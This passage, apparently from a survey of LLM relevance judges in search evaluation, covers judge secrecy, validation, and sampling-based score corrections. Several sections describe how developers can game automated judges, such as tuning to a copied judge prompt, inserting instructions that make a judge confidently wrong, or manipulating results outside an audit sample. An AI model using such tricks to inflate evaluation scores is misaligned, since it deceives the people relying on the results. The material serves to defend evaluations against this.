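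Publishing the judge helps later users, whose systems often return documents that nobody has labelled. However, Balog and colleagues advise against using a language model only to fill these gaps in a set of human labels. Suppose that an assessor graded an old system's first three passages 2, 0 and 0. A new system returns three unlabelled passages that the assessor would also have graded 2, 0 and 0, but a lenient LLM judge gives them 3, 1 and 0. The old system's DCG is 2, and the new system's is 3 + 1/1.58, or 3.63. The two systems are equally good, but the new one appears about 80% better because a different judge graded its passages. To compare them fairly, the researcher would have to use the LLM judge's labels for both systems, which removes the advantage of having human labels.

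### Whether developers can guess a hidden judge

Clarke and Dietz argue that secrecy offers limited protection because participants can approximate a judge they have not seen. Their example is uwc1, the Waterloo run that did far better under UMBRELA than under human assessors. The team built it with GPT-4o, the same model as the judge, but used an older prompt that Faggioli and colleagues had published in 2023 instead of UMBRELA's. Hiding UMBRELA's prompt would therefore probably not have stopped them, though hiding which model the judge used might have made more difference.

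The RAGTIME baselines show how closely an outsider can match AutoARGUE with a model from another family. The Qwen judge did not have AutoARGUE's prompts or nuggets, but it ordered 84% of pairs of runs the same way for nugget coverage. But having the real prompt did not guarantee a close copy. When Farzi and colleagues ran AutoARGUE's citation prompt on Llama 3.1 and combined the results slightly differently, their ranking differed from the official one on 27% of pairs. Many of these runs may have had nearly equal scores, which small differences between the judges could easily reorder. Neither result shows how much a developer would gain by tuning a system to the copy.

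A simple model shows what that gain would depend on. Suppose that tuning a system to the right judge inflates its score by g, and that tuning it to a wrong judge still produces a share s of that inflation. If the organisers choose at random from n judges and the developer guesses one of them, then

expected inflation = g × (1 + (n − 1) × s) / n

With five possible judges, secrecy cuts the expected inflation to 20% of g if none of the gain carries over from one judge to another. The figure is 60% if half of the gain carries over, and 84% if 80% does. Adding more possible judges doesn't help much, because the expected inflation can't fall below s × g, where s is the share of the gain that carries over.

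Secrecy therefore helps only if the possible judges make different mistakes. Meng and colleagues found that judges tend to favour rerankers from related model families, and studies of panels have found that even unrelated models share many errors, so s is probably well above zero. No published study appears to have measured s for relevance judges by tuning systems to one judge and scoring them with another.

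### Hiding a method and hiding queries or labels

New queries and human labels have an important advantage over a secret prompt because a developer can't compute them in advance, while anyone with a similar model can apply an LLM judge to any query. A system that correctly predicts an LLM judge's hidden grades also reproduces the judge's mistakes, so it gets credit for passages that people would reject. Correctly predicting human assessors' hidden grades means finding what the assessors wanted, which is what a search system is supposed to do. Human labels can therefore remain a fair test even if systems become very good at predicting them, as long as nobody leaks them.

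Human-written nuggets fall somewhere in between. Anticipating what a person wants to know is a skill, but a system might guess an assessor's list only because the questions are obvious or because a similar model drafted them. Dietz and colleagues call such guessable lists predictable secrets. They suggest asking a model to predict the list, or calculating the probability the model assigns to its exact wording. Researchers could then replace the human list with the predicted one and see how much the ranking of systems changes. If it hardly changes, the human list provided little independent information.

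The benefit of hiding queries depends on who runs the systems. In an ordinary TREC track, teams receive the queries and run their systems themselves, so they have time to grade their results with the judge they guess will be used, then revise them. If they had to submit software to TIRA instead, they would never see the queries. They couldn't adjust results by hand, but their software could still include a copy of the judge, which would work just as well on hidden queries.

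Hidden queries are more effective against memorised test data. Few companies disclose what they train their models on, so Dietz and colleagues recommend that a trusted organisation keep some queries permanently private. If a system does much worse on these queries than on the public ones, it may have memorised the public labels. A system that contains a copy of the judge would show no such drop, because its advantage carries over to every new query. Detecting this advantage requires human labels for the new queries.

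### One judge for every system

The rule against filling gaps with a language model follows from Balog and colleagues' broader guideline that every system in a comparison should have the same judge, with the same model, prompt and settings. They also recommend using several models as judges, reporting how much the scores vary between them, and having people check a representative sample of the results. Dietz and colleagues accept LLM judgments in research papers if the researchers have recently validated the judge against real users' judgments, supplement it with other measures, make sure it did not influence the system's development, and measure and address its known biases.

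One safeguard that Dietz and colleagues suggest conflicts with the same-judge rule. To prevent judges from favouring related systems, they propose a majority vote that leaves out any judge related to the system being scored, so different systems would have different panels. Suppose, for simplicity, that organisers average the scores of three judges, and that two equally good systems would each get 0.80 from judge A and 0.65 from judges B and C. The one unrelated to any of the judges averages 0.70. The one built on judge A's model is scored only by B and C and averages 0.65, so it ranks lower only because judge A gives every system higher scores than B and C do.

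Organisers could avoid this by removing judge A for all systems, but in a campaign with dozens of teams they might soon run out of judges. They could instead reserve a model for evaluation and forbid teams from using it. Dietz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Valence, a workplace AI coaching company that uses separate models to write and score its responses. A company can enforce such a rule because it controls both the system and its evaluation. TREC would have to rely on teams' descriptions of their systems unless it ran all the software itself. Even a reserved model may also share training data with the models teams use.

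### Choosing the judge after seeing the results

Outside an evaluation campaign, the researcher who develops a system often also chooses the judge, and that choice can change which system ranks higher. In Balog and colleagues' results for the 2019 Deep Learning queries, the order of two rerankers depends on which judge scores them. The table gives nDCG over the top ten results.

| Judge | RankT5 | Paired comparisons by FLAN-T5-XL |
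|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | 0.731 | 0.716 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 0.907 | 0.924 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.916 | 0.909 |

A researcher promoting RankT5 could report only Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores, and one promoting the other reranker could report only Gemini 1.5 Flash's. Both could fully describe their model, prompt and settings and still mislead readers. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but papers often claim improvements of about this size.

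Researchers can usually choose from many more than three judges. *Judging the Judges* (2025) reports on an earlier challenge in which teams submitted their own LLM judges. Across 22 of these, scores for agreement with human labels on the four-grade scale ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Eight versions from one team ranged from 0.17 to 0.39. If two systems were equally good and each judge were equally likely to prefer either one, at least one of five independent judges would prefer the researcher's system 97% of the time. Real judges share errors, so the true figure is lower, but a researcher can create a new judge with almost no effort by changing the prompt or the number of nuggets. Auto-Judge's starter kit is designed to make such variations easy to run, and it records the settings of each one in a file. If a researcher published all the files, they could help readers see what the researcher had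 tried.

Preregistration is a common remedy for selective reporting in other fields. A researcher publishes a dated analysis plan before collecting the data, then has to follow it or explain any change. For an LLM judge, the plan would name the model version, prompt, settings and measure. This would stop a researcher from openly switching judges after an unfavourable result.

Registering the judge in advance would not stop someone from privately trying twenty judges and registering the best one the next day. In a medical trial, the data don't exist until patients have taken part, but with a public test collection the queries, documents and often the human labels are already available, so running another judge might take an afternoon. Registering early also lets developers tune their systems to the judge, which secrecy is meant to prevent.

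Registration works better if the researcher first finalises the system, for example by submitting its software to TIRA, then registers the judge, and only then receives new queries. The researcher could still choose a judge that had favoured the system on old queries, and a judge that uses the same model as the system would probably favour it on new ones too. The researcher would lose that choice if someone else picked the judge or drew it at random from a published list.

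When no new queries are available, a researcher can report the results from every judge on a standard list, which would extend Balog and colleagues' advice to show how scores vary between judges. Someone else has to choose the list, because the researcher could otherwise pick a favourable one. Checklists for authors provide weaker protection. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist on which authors report whether a model evaluated other models' output directly, annotated text that no model had written, or both. The answers help readers understand the judge that a paper reports, but readers can't check whether the author tried other judges and left them out.

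## Using fresh human judgments to check and correct the judge

Developers can't obtain new human grades in advance, so organisers who can afford some human grading can use it to check whether a judge's scores for the current systems still agree with human grades, and to correct those scores.

### Why a judge's validation expires

Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that organisers must validate a judge again in every evaluation cycle, however well it did the first time. The argument has four steps:

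1. Researchers validate a judge on the systems that exist at the time, such as the entries to one challenge.
2. Developers find that the same judge works well inside a system, for example as a reranker, a filter for training data or a source of training labels. Human assessors confirm that these systems improve.
3. Once a system uses the judge's signal, its score partly measures its access to that signal.
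4. As more developers do this, the systems that the judge scores become less like the ones in the validation, which then says little about how well the judge works.

The second and third steps have direct support. When Clarke and Dietz reranked TREC runs with UMBRELA's labels, the runs improved according to human judgments, but UMBRELA became much worse at comparing them. The fourth step is partly a prediction. Dietz names several rerankers and one answer-writing system that use such a judge, but doesn't estimate what share of new systems do. No published study appears to have followed one judge over several years of entries, so a validation might hold for one cycle or several. Repeating it every cycle is sensible because organisers can't tell from the judge's own scores whether it has stopped working.

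Dietz also argues that, even without copying, a judge can separate two systems only by qualities its model can detect. As systems improve, more of their answers satisfy everything the judge checks, so it gives the systems similar scores even if people still prefer one. The weak agreement about the leading systems in TREC's 2024 and 2025 tracks fits this explanation, though near-ties and small samples could produce the same pattern.

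### Four conditions for using a judge

Dietz lists four conditions under which a judge's scores are reliable:

1. The judge is independent of the system it scores, and the two don't share a model family, prompts or training signals.
2. The judge answers several narrow questions that people can inspect, and doesn't give a single overall grade.
3. The evaluation relies on material that a language model can't guess, such as nuggets that people wrote.
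4. People audit the judge in every cycle, using current systems and new human material.

Organisers can meet the last three conditions through the design of the evaluation, but independence also depends on what developers put into their systems. Narrow questions alone offer little protection. AutoARGUE checks one nugget or citation at a time, yet Crucible scored close to 1 once it had the prompts and the nuggets. Dietz concedes that it is getting harder for people to write material that a model can't guess. The audit matters most because it can show that one of the other conditions has failed.

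### Whether developers can build human judgment into a system

Dietz argues that developers can copy any software safeguard. If organisers use several judges or vary the prompt, a developer can do the same inside a system. Human judgment "cannot be embedded as a reusable system component in the same way". *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* explains that this is because human judgment stays outside the process by which developers optimise their systems, not because people have some special ability.

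Developers do build human judgment into systems, though, both directly by training on past assessors' labels and indirectly. Parry and colleagues describe how developers often train a new ranker to imitate an older one, chosen because it did well on a popular test collection. The new ranker can then inherit the opinions of that collection's assessors without training on their labels. This could have happened many times with the 2019 Deep Learning collection, which papers at just two conferences in 2024 cited 32 times.

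Parry and colleagues suggest that test collections can therefore expire. A system that scored higher on the 2019 collection than their new annotators did might have learned how one group of annotators interpreted the queries, without becoming more useful. They know of no such system yet.

Dietz's claim is therefore wrong about old human labels and mostly right about new ones. A system can't copy new human grades, so one that predicts them well is usually just a good search system. The exception is when assessors make predictable mistakes, such as giving too much weight to matching words, because a developer could learn those mistakes from old labels and exploit them.

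### Correcting scores with a random sample

Fresh grades can do more than show that a judge is wrong. If assessors grade a random sample of a system's results, organisers can estimate the judge's average error on that system and remove it:

corrected score = mean of the judge's grades over all results + mean of (human grade − judge's grade) over the sample

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that it is unbiased for samples of any size, so the corrected score, averaged over all the samples that organisers might have drawn, equals the human score. The corrected score from any one sample can still be too high or too low.

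The correction works even if a developer has manipulated the judge. Suppose a run has 1,000 results and a trick makes the judge accept another 100 of them, all worthless. The first part of the formula rises by 0.10. On average, a tenth of a random sample will come from those 100 results, and assessors will reject them, so the second part falls by 0.10. The two changes cancel, whatever the trick was, even if organisers don't know there was one.

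This correction depends on the sample coming from the same set of results that the judge scored. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) makes the general point that the correction removes a model's bias because the model's average on the labelled sample and its average on everything else estimate the same quantity. A developer who knew which results the assessors would read could manipulate only the others. The judge's average would rise, but the sample would show no errors, so the inflated score would go uncorrected. Organisers should therefore draw the sample only after teams have submitted their runs.

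Assessors also shouldn't see the judge's grades, because they might simply accept them, and the judge's errors would then look rarer than they are.

### A worked example

In a constructed example, a system's score is the share of its results that are relevant. The judge accepts 80% of system A's results and 72% of system B's. Human assessors then grade 100 random results from each system. Among the results the judge had accepted, they reject 20 of A's and 5 of B's. They agree with all of the judge's rejections.

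| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Mean of human minus judge in the sample | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Corrected score | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The correction turns A's lead of 0.08 into a lead of 0.07 for B. To find out whether chance could explain B's lead, organisers need its standard error, which measures how much the lead would vary from one sample to another. Each sampled result contributes either −1 or 0 to the correction. If the share of errors is e, the variance of these contributions is e(1 − e), or 0.16 for A and 0.0475 for B. The judge has graded every result, so its averages add no sampling error if the aim is only to score these results.

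standard error = √(0.16/100 + 0.0475/100) = 0.046

z = 0.07 / 0.046 = 1.5

Significance conventionally requires a z of at least 1.96, so this sample doesn't establish that B is better. It does establish that the judge is more lenient to A, because its error rates on the two systems differ by 0.15, or 3.3 standard errors. An audit can thus reveal unequal treatment with a much smaller sample than it needs to determine which system is better.

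At the same error rates, z would reach 1.96 with about 163 sampled results per system. But if B's true lead were 0.07, a sample of that size would give a significant result only about half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 330 results per system.

Without the judge, assessors would have to grade about 362 results per system to reach a z of 1.96, compared with 163 when organisers combine the assessors' grades with the judge's. Using the judge more than halves the grading they have to do, even though it ranked the systems in the wrong order.

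If assessors saw the judge's grades and left half of its errors uncorrected, the corrections would shrink to −0.10 and −0.025. A would then score 0.70 and B 0.695, and the wrong system would still be ahead.

### Why systems can't share one correction

Measuring the judge's errors once and applying the same correction to every system would save labels, but it cannot change which system wins. In the example, the average correction is −0.125. Applying it to both scores leaves A ahead by 0.08, as before.

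Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines a more elaborate way to share. Epidemiologists use a formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Applying it to a judge requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the proportion of relevant results it accepts, and its specificity, which is the proportion of non-relevant results it rejects.

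corrected score = (judge's score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula's denominator, J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. If these figures are the same for every system, organisers can measure them on one system and reuse them for the others.

Suppose evaluators measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on 100 results sampled from A, and the judge accepted 80 of them. Assessors rejected 40, and the judge rejected 20 of those 40, so its specificity is 0.5. The judge accepted every result the assessors accepted, so its sensitivity is 1. J, the sum of sensitivity and specificity minus 1, is therefore 0.5.

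| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Each system's own correction | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Average correction for both | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| A's sensitivity and specificity for both | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Using the shared figures doubles A's false lead to 0.16, because the formula divides the difference between the systems by J. Manipulation makes this problem likely, since a developer who fools the judge makes it less accurate on one system than on the others.

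Fiedler found a real case of this, though with judges marking exam answers rather than search results. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 0.048 higher than Qwen's. The judges' raw marks put it 0.127 and 0.115 lower, and the shared correction increased the error, putting it 0.330 and 0.218 lower. The true difference was well outside the confidence intervals. Both judges had marked Gemma 3 far less accurately than Qwen, with J at 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen.

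Correcting each model separately put Gemma 3 ahead, but the estimated lead of 0.13 to 0.15 was about three times too large. When the judges are this poor, the method relies mainly on the human-labelled answers, so anything unusual about that sample stays in the estimate.

In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, J was moderate for both, and the tests found no clear difference between them. The shared correction still showed Qwen significantly ahead. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for every system, but treats similar values only as a sign that sharing a correction might be safe.

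Errors in search evaluation can be just as uneven. Otero and colleagues suggest that the significant differences GPT-4's labels missed mostly involved a few runs that it repeatedly misjudged.

### Confidence intervals from model-generated labels

Search measures such as DCG give one score per query, so organisers have to sample queries instead of single results. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I*, adapted the correction to this setting. They used human labels for n queries and a model's labels for a larger number N, and calculated a 95% confidence interval:

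corrected score ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the judge's scores / N)

The second term under the square root is there because the researchers wanted to know how a system would do on all the queries it might receive, not just the N they had.

The judge, an older open model from Google called Flan-UL2, badly needed correcting. On queries from the Deep Learning tracks, the average DCG of BM25's top ten results was 8.25 with human labels and 12.93 with the model's. Flan-UL2's own ranking scored 12.81 with human labels and 23.73 with the model's, well above a ranking built from the human labels.

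The researchers tested the intervals on BM25's results by repeating the experiment 500 times and counting how often the interval contained the true score. On the Deep Learning queries, the corrected intervals contained it at least 95% of the time with fewer than 20 human-labelled queries. On Robust04, a collection with longer documents, they needed up to 40. A standard method that used only the human labels needed at least 40 on the Deep Learning queries and was still just short of 95% with 100 on Robust04. However, the corrected intervals were wider than the standard ones on the Deep Learning queries and about the same width on Robust04.

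A second method gave the narrowest intervals. It replaces each grade with an optimistic and a pessimistic version, based on the model's confidence, then adjusts the distance between them until the resulting range contains the true score for enough samples of human-labelled queries. It needed slightly more labels, up to 30 on the first collection and 50 on the second, but it can also give an interval for a single query.

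Oosterhuis and colleagues then corrupted the judge, in the most extreme case by reversing its preferences. Both kinds of interval still contained the true score at least 95% of the time, though they became wider than the standard intervals when the corruption was severe.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't test manipulation by a developer. The corruption affected the labelled and unlabelled queries equally, and the researchers scored only one system at a time. They didn't test a system that had exploited the judge, or compare such a system with one that hadn't.

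Later work extends the method to other measures. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapts it to the share of relevant documents among the top few results, with as few as 100 human-labelled queries. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports results on a collection of shopping searches. Adding 60,000 queries labelled by Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 labelled by humans reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. Having humans label about 18 more queries would have had the same effect. Adding only 3,000 model-labelled queries worked nearly as well as adding 60,000.

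Divekar also describes a test on a live search system at Amazon. Experts spent two hours producing 100 labels, and the corrected scores ranked three versions of the system. The top-ranked version also did best with customers, raising daily sales by about 4%. According to Divekar, the model's labels alone couldn't distinguish the versions because they inflated all three scores similarly. That can't be the full explanation, because an equal increase would leave the differences unchanged. The judge may have been so lenient that it hid the differences between the versions.

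Divekar's version also gives the judge a weight, which is close to 1 when the judge is accurate, so the method makes full use of the judge's labels. The weight shrinks towards 0 if the judge is poor, and the score then depends almost entirely on the human sample. A manipulated judge would therefore make the human labels less useful, but not worthless.

### Random and targeted audits

When the budget is limited, having people check results at random seems wasteful, because many of the judge's grades are obviously right. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi et al., 2024) describes a method that sends assessors the documents about which the model is least certain, meaning those where its two most likely grades are closest in probability. The method uses each human label to estimate how reliable the model's probabilities are, then adjusts the grades of the documents that nobody checked.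 On four TREC collections, it ranked systems more accurately than the alternatives at almost every budget.

Those collections contained ordinary runs, and the method could easily miss manipulation. An inserted query or instruction may make the judge confidently wrong, and the document would then never reach an assessor. Yu and colleagues found that a small judge was about as confident in its false acceptances as in its correct ones. The method also learns one adjustment for all systems, so it has the same weakness as any shared correction.

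Organisers could target other warning signs, such as disagreement between two judges or text that looks like an instruction. This should find more errors per label, but the sample's raw error rate can't be used to correct the scores. Suppose a filter flags 200 of system A's 1,000 results, and the judge is wrong about 120 of those and 80 of the other 800, so its true error rate is 20%. An assessor who checks 50 flagged and 50 unflagged results would expect to find 30 errors among the flagged results and 5 among the rest. Using the raw rate of 35% would lower A's score from 0.80 to 0.45 instead of 0.60.

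Weighting each group by its real size corrects this, giving 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. Simple weights work when organisers set the sampling plan in advance, but not when they use early labels to decide what to check next. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most correction methods assume the plan is fixed, though some recent ones allow it to change.

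It is probably safest to base the scores on a random sample and use targeted checks to investigate suspicious runs. A random sample can also find manipulation that no filter was designed to detect. If 2% of a run's results are manipulated, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. Rarer manipulation is easier to miss but has less effect on the score.

Assessors could also mark the text that led to their grade. If the judge had to mark its evidence too, as the models tested by Saha and colleagues did, organisers could see whether it had relied on an inserted sentence or had misunderstood a genuine one.

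### Cost and disagreement among assessors

Assessors for the older TREC collection that cost about $15,000 judged roughly 120 documents an hour, at about 17 cents per document. At those rates, grading 163 results for each of 60 systems would take about 80 hours and cost about $1,700, not counting training and software. That makes 9,780 labels, close to the number NIST's assessors produced by hand in 2024.

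Smaller differences take far more labels to detect. With the error rates from the worked example, a gap of 0.02 would need about 2,000 labels per system to reach a z of 1.96. Sampling is therefore a practical way to catch a system with a badly inflated score, but not to rank 60 similar systems exactly.

Organisers can reduce labelling costs by choosing one random set of queries for all the systems. Each system still gets a correction from its own results, but a single label serves every system that returned the passage. Comparing systems on the same queries also removes some of the noise from differences in query difficulty. But results for the same query tend to resemble each other, so 100 labels spread over ten queries provide less information than one label from each of 100 queries.

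For nDCG, assessors also have to grade enough of the pool to establish the ideal ranking. TREC's 2024 track has UMBRELA's labels for all 301 queries and human labels for 27. If the 27 queries are close to a random sample, organisers could correct every run's score without collecting new labels.

Every correction moves the score towards the opinion of whichever assessors did the grading. In Parry and colleagues' study, the passages that different annotators called relevant had an overlap of only 0.15, compared with 0.36 in Voorhees's earlier study. Organisers could probably reduce such disagreement by writing down what the searcher wants before the grading starts.

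Random disagreement widens the interval but favours no system, so it is less harmful than a systematic difference between assessors. If different assessors graded A's and B's samples, and A's assessor rejected 5 more results in 100 only because of a stricter standard, that difference would account for 0.05 of B's 0.07 lead. The same assessor should therefore grade every system's results for a given query, without knowing which system returned them.

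### Nuggets that people write with a model's help

Long written answers are harder to audit, because people find it difficult to give a single grade to a whole report. Dietz warns that assessors working without support get tired, miss details and change their standards as they go. Her annotation tool has them write nuggets instead:

1. The assessor reads answers from several systems, in random order and without the systems' names, and highlights important text or writes a short note.
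2. The assessor labels each point as something an answer must include, should include or should avoid.
3. A language model turns the point into a clear question, which the assessor can edit.
4. The model shows which answers contain the nugget, with quotations, so that the assessor can see whether the wording is too broad or too narrow.

In an example about the demand for avocados, the assessor highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico and adds a note. The model turns these into a question about how rising demand has contributed to crime. The model is not allowed to suggest its own topics, so every nugget starts with something a person chose.

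The tool is a prototype, and Dietz reports no study of how people use it. The assessors also get their ideas from the systems' answers, so they may not think of an important fact that every system leaves out. If many systems use similar models, the list could still reflect what those models tend to write.

In a further step, the assessor sees the system ranking that the nuggets produce and can change the weights. Dietz intends this as a quality check, but an assessor could also use it to adjust the list until the ranking looks right. It would be safer to do this on practice systems and freeze the list before scoring the systems being evaluated.

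Human nuggets also don't protect the matching step, which a language model still performs. This step caused much of the disagreement with human assessors in the RAGTIME data. Organisers could correct nugget scores the same way as relevance grades, by having assessors check a random sample of each system's matches against the nugget list.
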